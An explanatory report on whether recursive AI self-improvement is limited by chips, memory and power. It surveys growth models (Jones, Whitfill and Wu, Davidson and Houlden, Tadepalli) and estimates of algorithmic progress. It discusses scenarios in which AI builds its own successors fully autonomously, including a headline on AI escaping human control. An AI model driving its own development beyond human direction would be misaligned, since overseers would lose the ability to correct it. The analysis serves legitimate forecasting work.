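# Hardware constraints on recursive self-improvement: whether capability gains require new chips, memory and power

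## What self-improvement is and where hardware enters it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It was a thought experiment for decades, but the leading AI companies now use their own models to write code, run experiments and monitor the training of the next models, and some publish figures on how far this has gone. This work requires specialised chips, fast memory attached to them, and power and cooling equipment. If better AI comes mostly from better ideas, a company could keep improving its systems with the machines it already has, but if each advance needs more machines, then however capable the AI becomes, its progress will be limited by how quickly chip factories and electricity grids can meet the demand.

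### From Good's argument to current definitions

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could in turn design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

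The steps go from one design to the next without counting the cost of building anything. They also assume that each improvement is not much harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if the loop runs short of an essential input.

Cunningham and colleagues say the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 and 2008, and plausibly coined it. He had in mind a "seed AI", a program that keeps rewriting its own workings and getting better at rewriting them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky predicted that such a process would either flatline or "FOOM" (slang for a sudden runaway), and that it was very unlikely to progress at anything like a human pace.

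Hardware hardly figures in that picture, since the program edits itself on the machine it already runs on. A present-day language model, by contrast, is an enormous collection of numbers, its weights, which training gradually adjusts, and a substantially better model usually requires another long round of training. So it is not obvious what the "self" is. Salvaggio (2026) makes this point in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and doubts that many copies of one model can supply the variety that continued improvement needs. In practice, a line of models improves, with each model helping to produce the next.

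Companies disagree about how much AI help in building AI counts as recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, reserves the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. Anthropic says that no system can do this yet and that the outcome is not inevitable. The November 2026 instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* defines it more loosely as the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is already under way.

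Cunningham and colleagues avoid the dispute by asking about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as chips or human researchers. A closely related term, "software-only intelligence explosion", refers to ever faster AI progress driven by better software alone, with the amount of hardware held fixed.

### How much of the research AI already does

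AI does much of the work of carrying out AI development but makes far fewer of the decisions about what to do. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain.

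Anthropic also gives each new model the same exercise, which is to make the training code for a small AI model run as fast as possible. The average speedup went from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4×. (The size of the multiple depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so the comparison with the person tells more than the 52.)

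Judgement is harder to measure. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone down a wrong path and asked models for a better next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. In a second set of moments, where the human's step had been strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

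OpenAI estimates that its agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer) completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad…* (2026) includes the caveat that part of that rise may come from changes in which tasks people hand over. The same article reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working ideas out in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent.

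### One cycle of building a model

In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. A much simpler cycle is enough to show where hardware comes in.

An improvement to an AI model starts with an idea, such as a different network architecture or a better way of choosing training text. If a person has the idea, this step takes almost no computing.

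Someone then has to test whether the change works by training small models with and without it and comparing them. Chips start to matter at this step. Computing is measured in FLOPs. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a leading AI chip can perform up to about a thousand trillion of them per second. Experiment compute is the computing used to test research ideas, as distinct from training compute, which is used to train a given model.

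Experiments and other preparatory work take up most of the research computing budget. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they estimated 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the operations performed is probably somewhat smaller than their share of spending.

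An idea that survives goes into a large training run. The first stage, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text. Its training compute is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the duration. Take 100,000 chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 30% of that peak for 100 days:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

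An AI chip draws around 1,000 watts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), so 100,000 chips alone would draw 100 megawatts. Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked beside it, to hold the model's weights and intermediate results. A network connects the chips so that thousands can work on one model at once.

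Two terms in that product can grow without new machines. Better software can raise the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach, and the company can train for longer. According to Epoch AI, longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. But there are economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027.

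Much of the next stage, post-training, is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Because the model must generate a great many attempts, this stage is more like running a model than pre-training one. Denain and Wu assume that it uses a smaller fraction of each chip's peak speed than pre-training does.

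In the final step, the trained model does work that includes research. The computing used to run it is called inference compute, and here memory often matters more than arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through the example of a model with a trillion weights at half a byte each, which take up 500 gigabytes on their own. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens. They can process a long input in parallel, so the speed of arithmetic limits how fast they read. They write one token at a time, and for every token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, together with stored data on everything the model has read so far. One fetch of the weights can serve hundreds of conversations at once, but each conversation needs its own stored data.

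Long inputs reduce how much output chips can produce, and research agents have long inputs because they read codebases, logs and earlier results. Epoch AI estimates that the same stock of chips produces one-fortieth as many output tokens per second when each request has 128,000 tokens of input as when it has 8,000.

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human effort, according to the September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026).

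The model can now propose the next idea, which closes the cycle. Running the model can also take up chips needed to test that idea, because to a large extent the same machines can run experiments, train models, host AI researchers or serve paying customers. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* that heavy consumer demand may slow AI-driven research by leaving less capacity for it.

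### What it means for a better method to replace chips

For a training run, halving the compute needed has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. Suppose a model of a certain ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and a researcher finds a method that needs half that. The company can now train the same model on half the chips, or use all its chips to train a model that would have required twice as many under the old method.

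Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it has doubled in the example. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so it has also doubled, without any new hardware.

The factor can become very large over several years. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress with a 700-fold reduction, between 2019 and 2026, in the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss. GPT-2 is a language model that OpenAI built in 2019, and pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training.

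Halving the compute needed for training is only partly equivalent to doubling the number of chips. Twice as many chips would also let the company run twice as many experiments and twice as many copies of its AI researcher. A method that halves training compute may do neither, because the finished model may need as much compute to run as before. Efficiency gains are also specific to a level of capability, so a 700-fold gain in matching a small model from 2019 may not be a 700-fold gain in training the largest models of 2026.

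### Three separate questions

People who argue about whether AI can improve itself without new hardware are often answering different questions.

One question is whether any gain is possible on fixed hardware. A single method that halves training compute, found and tested on machines the company already owns, is enough to show that it is.

Another question is whether the gains can keep accelerating there. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twelve months. If the next two take nine and six months, progress is accelerating. If they take eighteen and twenty-seven, progress is slowing, though the total gains may still be large. The answer depends on whether better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of research slows it, a condition economists can state precisely.

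It is a further question whether gains on fixed hardware would be as large as those made with growing hardware. Imagine that chips and algorithmic efficiency both triple every year, so that effective compute grows ninefold. Freeze the chips, and effective compute grows threefold at best. It may well grow by less, because the experiments that produced the efficiency gains were using the extra chips too. Software progress could even accelerate on fixed hardware and still lag, for years, behind what the same researchers would have achieved with more machines. (An AI that designs better chips does not change this comparison, since somebody has to manufacture those chips and they count as new hardware.)

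Evidence on one of these questions is easily mistaken for evidence on another. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the evaluation organisation METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The finding does not show what would happen if training compute stopped growing, because METR ruled out only faster growth.

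Anthropic's essay describes three possible futures. In the first, which Anthropic considers unlikely, the trend stalls, perhaps because chip fabrication or the electricity grid cannot keep up. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set the direction. In the third, AI builds its own successors, and the pace depends entirely on how much compute is available or on how quickly the AI finds ways to use it more efficiently.

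The disagreement rests on two intuitions. One is that intelligence is mostly a matter of method, so a system that can improve its own methods can become far more capable on the machines it has. The other is that nobody knows which methods work until they have tried them at scale, so producing ideas faster only means that more of them are waiting for chips to test them on.

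## Growth models of self-improvement on a fixed stock of chips

Economists modeled research that builds on its own results long before AI could do research. The same equations can represent both the intuition that better methods produce better researchers and the intuition that testing ideas requires chips. Most of the models hold the number of chips constant and assume AI does some or all of the research, in order to determine whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

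### The Jones equation

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for the amount of research labour, it reads:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

The left side is the speed at which efficiency improves, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers produce only about 1.5 times as much. The exponent β stands for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

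growth rate of A = δ × L^λ ÷ A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, the fraction's numerator stays constant while its denominator grows, so the percentage gain shrinks each year. Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern, needing ever more research effort to keep growing at a steady rate.

Now suppose that an AI can do everything a human researcher does. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of it, so research labour is proportional to A. Replacing L with A makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

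An intelligence explosion is possible even if ideas get harder to find, provided the AI workforce grows faster than the difficulty. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Noah Smith, 2026) reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a growth model of this kind and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. That makes an explosion less likely, by an amount that depends on the size of β.

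Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a toy numerical example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two copies. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the next two instead take 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If that pattern continues, the doubling times add up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model is infinite.

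Eth and Davidson estimate the return to research at roughly 1 to 4, based on past progress in image recognition and other kinds of software. They then cut this to between 0.5 and 2, because the people who made that progress had more chips every year. The size of the cut is a judgement, and the resulting range allows for both outcomes. Even if progress eventually fizzles, it could be fast at first. With a return of 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one month, AI software would improve about 30-fold in ten months before slowing down a lot.

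### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The number of copies is a crude measure of an AI workforce, because newer models are also more capable. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a model in which A only multiplies the number of copies describes an efficiency explosion, and that gains in intelligence could also contribute to a real explosion.

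Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by splitting the loop into steps. Better algorithms raise capability, more capable AI adds to research effort, and research effort improves the algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, meaning the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Call the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency c, and the response of research effort to capability s. When A rises by 1%, the speed of improvement changes by this many percent:

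(1 − β) + λ × s × c

The (1 − β) is the direct effect in the Jones equation, and the rest is the loop through AI. If the total is more than 1, the speed of improvement grows faster than A itself, so the growth rate rises, with no new chips or people. Rearranging gives the condition for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × s × c > 1

The product of three quantities has to be more than 1: the return to research, the response of research effort to capability, and the response of capability to better algorithms.

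Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1 by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort, both about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale that combines many benchmarks into one score. Across past models, each 2.7-fold increase in training compute went with roughly 6.5 more ECI points, so c is 6.5 in these units. A tenfold increase is worth about 15 points. The condition then requires s to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

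When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the measured benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic staff reported a fourfold uplift from using Claude. If uplift rose from nothing to fourfold over those 16 points, it grew by ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% a point. On these figures, the loop is a bit more than half as strong as it needs to be.

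Much of this is guesswork, as Cunningham and colleagues say. They have almost no direct evidence on s, and they think the fourfold uplift, which staff self-reported, is very likely too high. The return of 1 depends on how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI researchers, which the companies don't publish. That estimate also leaves out recent growth in spending on running AI researchers, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The 6.5 is the best measured of the three numbers, but it rests on the assumption that a better algorithm acts just like more compute, which is false for scale-dependent improvements, methods that help more in larger training runs.

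The answer is sensitive to these inputs. The threefold yearly growth in efficiency comes from a 2024 study of pre-training. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year, which covers the whole process of building a model. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, so the 9% is enough.

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, is much more sceptical. In a September 2026 essay on Smith's blog, he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas the figures of Cunningham and colleagues imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. The weight given to labour can account for a gap of that size. Research effort includes compute as well as labour, so a fourfold uplift for researchers raises total effort by less than fourfold. If labour has a weight of one third, which is about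 the share of model development costs that went on researchers' pay in one of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite, total effort rises only by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per ECI point, and the loop is five times too weak.

But 9% and 3% are both averages over more than a year in which AI went from marginally useful to writing most of the code. If uplift had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be about 17% a point before adjusting for compute. Cunningham and colleagues expect s to be rising and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Naam concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

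Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either, because the elasticities can fall again. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Cutting that step's compute a hundredfold reduces the total by just under half and leaves almost nothing more to gain from it. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, meaning an acceleration that stalls until AI learns to improve the other step too. Some methods also have low ceilings. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its peak speed can only get twice as fast.

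### Adding experiments

In the simplest version of the loop, the extra AI researchers need chips to run on but none to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experiment compute. They replace L in the Jones equation with a research effort F that combines experiment compute, K, with cognitive labour, L, human and AI together:

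F = [γ K^ρ + (1 − γ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

This is a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, a standard tool in economics. γ is the weight on compute. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other and is distinct from the elasticities above. If researchers' wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to people by σ percent. The two inputs are complements, like drivers and lorries, if σ is below 1, and substitutes if it is above 1.

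Whitfill and Wu hold K fixed, let AI labour grow in proportion to A, and find three different conditions for explosive growth. In the notation of the Jones equation they are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas get easier to find as research advances |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | Labour's share of the effect outruns the growing difficulty |
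| Above 1 | λ > β | The same as if experiments needed no compute |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is below 1, fixed compute limits the effective research input, F, however much labour there is. Growth can then accelerate only if ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers alone would eventually set off an intelligence explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

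The height of the limit follows from the formula. Set both inputs to 1 today, so that F is 1. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows without end. What remains is γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights, γ is one half, and the maximum is 2^(σ/(1−σ)):

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum research effort, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
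| 0.87 | about 100 |
| 1 or above | no maximum |

If the speed of progress is proportional to F, these limits on F also limit the speed of progress. With an elasticity of 0.67, adding an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers to a laboratory today would make progress at most four times as fast. Progress would then slow down as the remaining ideas got harder to find.

These multiples are uncertain because they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.83, the ceiling falls from 32 to about 4 if compute has a weight of three quarters, and rises to about 1,000 if its weight is one quarter. Duplicated work also lowers the ceiling on the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold rise in effort makes progress only 8 times faster. Whether the elasticity is slightly below 1 or exactly 1 matters only in the very long run, because at 0.95 the ceiling is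 above 500,000.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

The low ceilings give sceptics a strong argument. Economists' estimates of how well labour replaces capital in the wider economy mostly imply speed limits between 2 and 100, and if AI research is similar, a software-only intelligence explosion would end early. Tom Davidson, one of the two people behind the toy model of papers and doublings, replies at length in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.)

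Some objections concern the estimates, which typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by factors of thousands. Estimates over longer periods are also higher, close to 1, perhaps because firms need years to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might reorganise in days or weeks. These are good reasons to doubt that the ceiling is exactly 4, but weaker reasons to believe it is high, because nobody has tested an elasticity of 1 at those ratios either. Thinking fast about how to reorganise also helps only if AIs can learn what works with far less computing per idea.

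Davidson also objects that the estimates measure the effect of adding workers, whereas an intelligence explosion would bring smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company. But if a smarter worker just counts as many ordinary workers in the formula, the ceiling doesn't change, because it already assumes infinite labour. Smarter workers raise the ceiling only if they get more out of each chip, which acts like extra compute. They might catch a bug before a run starts, for instance, or stop a hopeless run early. Researchers do save compute in these ways, so the objection has some merit, but assessing it requires an estimate of how much they can save.

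A stronger objection is that better algorithms reduce the compute that research experiments need. If A doubles, the same chips can train twice as many test models of a given ability. Both inputs to F then grow along with A, and doubling both doubles F, whatever the elasticity is. This removes the bottleneck and returns the condition to λ > β.

It comes back if the useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Whitfill and Wu have a second version of their model for this case, in which K gives way to the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford, its research compute divided by the compute of its largest training run. Better algorithms do nothing for that ratio, since they stretch the top and the bottom equally. (When Whitfill and Wu fit the two versions to company data, labour and compute come out as substitutes in one and complements in the other.)

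Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips. Algorithmic progress did not slow down, which is evidence against a strict need for experiments at the frontier. It is weaker evidence that progress would continue if the largest runs stopped growing, because some methods help only at larger scale, and each increase in scale may have made new ones available.

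Davidson also argues from plausibility. He finds a speed limit below 10 implausible, and one below 30 nearly so, because abundant researchers could try many things, such as running smaller experiments, optimising every part of the system and looking for approaches that need little computing. Only one of these approaches has to keep working. He concludes that the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. But this argument rests on what AI researchers can imagine doing, and he admits that a sceptic could accept the low limit. Approaches that need little computing, such as better prompts and tools around a finished model, may also be the first to stop yielding gains.

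Davidson argues that, if he is right about the range, bottlenecks would hardly matter early on, while AI labour is between 10 and 1,000 times the human contribution. The formula supports him at the lower end, where ten times the labour raises research effort 2.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at 1. But bottlenecks matter at the upper end, where a thousand times the labour raises it about 10-fold at 0.83 and 32-fold at 1, a threefold difference in speed.

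Overall, he estimates a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could multiply effective compute by 100,000 in under a year. At a threefold gain a year, that is more than ten years of software progress. An elasticity that caps the speedup at 4 or 6 times would rule this out.

### Simulating the explosion

Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulate the whole process in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from the day a company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast, and they keep compute constant from then on. In their model the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, so there is no ceiling from experiments. Software doubles again and again, and each doubling takes

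2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the one before, where r is the return to research, restricted to its cognitive part, and p says how much extra researchers working in parallel speed things up. As software nears its ultimate limits, which Davidson and Houlden place 6 to 16 factors of ten away, r falls to zero.

Davidson and Houlden run their model repeatedly, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges. The automated researchers initially make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20% at least ten years do. A year of progress is measured at the recent pace of software and hardware combined. They credit half of that pace to software, so with chips fixed, three years of progress requires six years' worth of software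 gains.

Most of the speed at the median comes from the initial jump. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings between the starting point and the limits. But even at a constant eight times its old pace, software progress would give four years of overall progress in one. The 60% therefore depends mainly on whether 900 times as much thinking can make research several times faster on the same chips. With an elasticity of 0.67 and equal weights, research could become at most four times faster, which is half the median jump.

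Davidson and Houlden reach their value of 1.2 for r by adjusting an initial estimate of 1.4 from image recognition. They double it because better training also makes models more capable, and raise it again, to 4, for gains made after pre-training. They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to worsen over time. The two adjustments for a fixed stock of chips cut r by more than half, from 4 to 1.7. If the doubling for capability is wrong, r ends up below 1 and progress slows from the start. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

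Another Forethought paper, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, estimates about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself. It treats loops through chip design and chip production separately.

### The time it takes to go round

All of these models treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers must train each model before it can help build the next, and a large training run on a fixed stock of chips takes months. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time and shows that it determines what kind of explosion is possible.

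When progress is proportional to a power of A greater than 1, the standard equation reaches infinity on a definite date, as the toy model did after eight months. That requires infinitely many generations before the date, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero. In the toy model, the tenth doubling would take less than five days. If each generation takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any date, and A stays finite as long as each improvement is finite.

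Growth could still be extremely fast. A model that doubled in the first six months, quadrupled in the next six and then grew 16-fold would outrun any exponential without ever heading for infinity on a particular day. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end, most likely, when the generation time can shrink no further. (Few people in the field believe in literal infinities anyway. The equations are supposed to fit for a while and then break down.)

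A developer can shorten each generation without buying chips by using part of an efficiency gain to train faster, but this leaves less of the gain to increase effective compute. Eth and Davidson give the example of a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, which a company could split into a training run three times shorter and a tenfold increase in effective compute. Davidson and Houlden tried a variant of their simulation in which training time halves whenever the pace of progress doubles. The results barely changed, as one would expect when the median case accelerates so little. The starting pace they assume is harder to reconcile with long training runs. If software had been doubling every three months, an eightfold jump in pace means a doubling every eleven days. A company that takes three months over each training run would need to get most of those doublings without retraining its main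 model.

### Two margins of progress

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. It models AI research as a large set of tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much of that work each chip does.

Improvements in efficiency and capability cannot make up for each other. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks with very little compute, but the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.61. At that value, research could go at most about 6 times faster while people still had to do half the tasks, and at most about 370 times faster once they did only a tenth. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more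 tasks, and the AI workforce never grows.

Each margin therefore has its own return to research, and both returns have to be above 1. Tadepalli estimates a capability return of 3.45, based on the growing length of the tasks AI can complete, and an efficiency return of only 1.07. Both are above 1 in 49% of simulated draws from the plausible ranges, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency is the weaker margin in 80% of the draws, and knowing its true rate of progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

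The chips in this model only run AI researchers. Tadepalli says that the model leaves out experiment compute and cannot be used to determine whether a shortage of training compute would stop an explosion. The omission also affects the efficiency return of 1.07. This is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year while compute for their experiments also grew rapidly. If research inputs as a whole grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the return is about 0.84 and the explosion dies out.

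## What the record of past models says about software and hardware progress

Every estimate of the return to research starts from how fast algorithmic efficiency has been growing. AI companies don't publish the data needed to calculate this rate, so outside researchers infer it from released models. Their central estimates range from about 3× to about 20× a year. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, raising the rate from 3× to 10× was enough to move the loop past the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

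### Measuring methods by subtraction

Economists have long measured technical progress by working out how much of a country's growth comes from extra workers and machines, and calling the rest productivity. Researchers do the same for AI models, with training compute as the input and performance as the output.

For each model they need an estimate of its training compute, a score on some measure of capability, and a release date. They then fit an equation such as

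score = a + b × ln(training compute) + d × years

where b is the number of points that go with a 2.7-fold increase in compute, and d is the number that models gain each year at the same compute. Suppose b is 6 and d is 6.6. To gain 6.6 points from compute alone, a developer would need e^(6.6/6), or three times as much of it, so algorithmic efficiency has tripled in a year.

This equation has no separate term for algorithms. The d term includes everything other than training compute that changes from year to year, such as cleaner training text, tuning aimed at the benchmark, and any drift in the errors of the compute estimates. For this reason, Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), prefers the term "software progress" and suspects that most of it comes from better data.

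A simpler version of the method omits the equation. The researcher picks a level of capability, finds the models that reach it, and measures how quickly the training compute they need falls over time. Each trend line is then based on only a few models, and the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 million.

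Comparisons over longer periods are more believable. OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 did five years earlier, but it scores much higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Ho estimates a gain of 2× to 5× a year from the relationship between compute and MMLU scores in OpenAI's models.

### From 3× to 10× a year

The 3× that many of the growth models rely on comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, which puts the total gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023 at about 22,000-fold. (Over eleven years that averages 2.5× a year, a little under the headline figure.)

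Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reached about 3.5× by a different method. They started from METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while compute also grew at a steady rate. In their model, the horizon depends on compute and algorithms, and algorithms improve only as experiment compute grows. This let them calculate how much of the horizon's growth came from algorithms.

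On those assumptions, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker point out that their model rules out a software-only intelligence explosion by construction, and they call the assumption behind this contestable. Their 3.5× rate therefore applies only if compute keeps growing. In their model, progress would fade on fixed hardware.

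Ho's 2026 figure of 10× a year is a best guess based on several earlier estimates, including two from 2025, one by Aaron Scher and one by Ho and colleagues. Its 80% range is 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | Pre-training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 2× to 40× | Mostly pre-training |
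| Scher (2025) | 16× to 20× | 2× to 200× | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method | 2× to 400× across methods | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho (2026) | 10× | 2× to 50× | All training |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The 2024 study leaves out post-training, where single innovations have typically been worth 5× to 30× in compute. The first reasoning models, which developers train to write out their working before they answer, gained roughly 10× on some science and mathematics tests. Later estimates include some of these gains, but none captures them fully, because companies publish little about their post-training compute. Progress may also have sped up since 2023. Part of the spread comes from the choice of statistical method, since the 2025 analysis by Ho and colleagues produced estimates from 6× to 20× depending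 on the method used.

One of Ho's papers wrongly assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time, which can bias its result in either direction. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, which Ho calls potentially devastating. With Whitfill's correction, the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of the paper's estimate.

Suppose, for example, that software efficiency triples every year and the typical developer's training compute grows 4.5-fold. If developers with ten times the compute also have software 1.6 times as efficient, the fit attributes their better software to compute, and measured software progress drops to 1.9× a year. If their software is instead less efficient by a factor of 1.6, measured progress rises to 5.8×. Correcting for this requires knowing how good each company's methods are, which is close to what the fit is meant to estimate.

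Ho concludes that the evidence is shoddy but that a rate of several times a year is still likely, because quite different approaches keep producing it. That seems right, but the conclusion covers roughly the past ten years, when developers also had more chips every year.

### Why the residual is not a forecast for fixed hardware

The fit can separate b from d only because some models are unusually small or large for their date. If every developer had trained one model a year, each with 4.5 times the compute of the last, the data would fit equally well whether the gains came from better methods or more compute. Real models vary more than that, but the trend in compute is still strong enough to leave the split uncertain.

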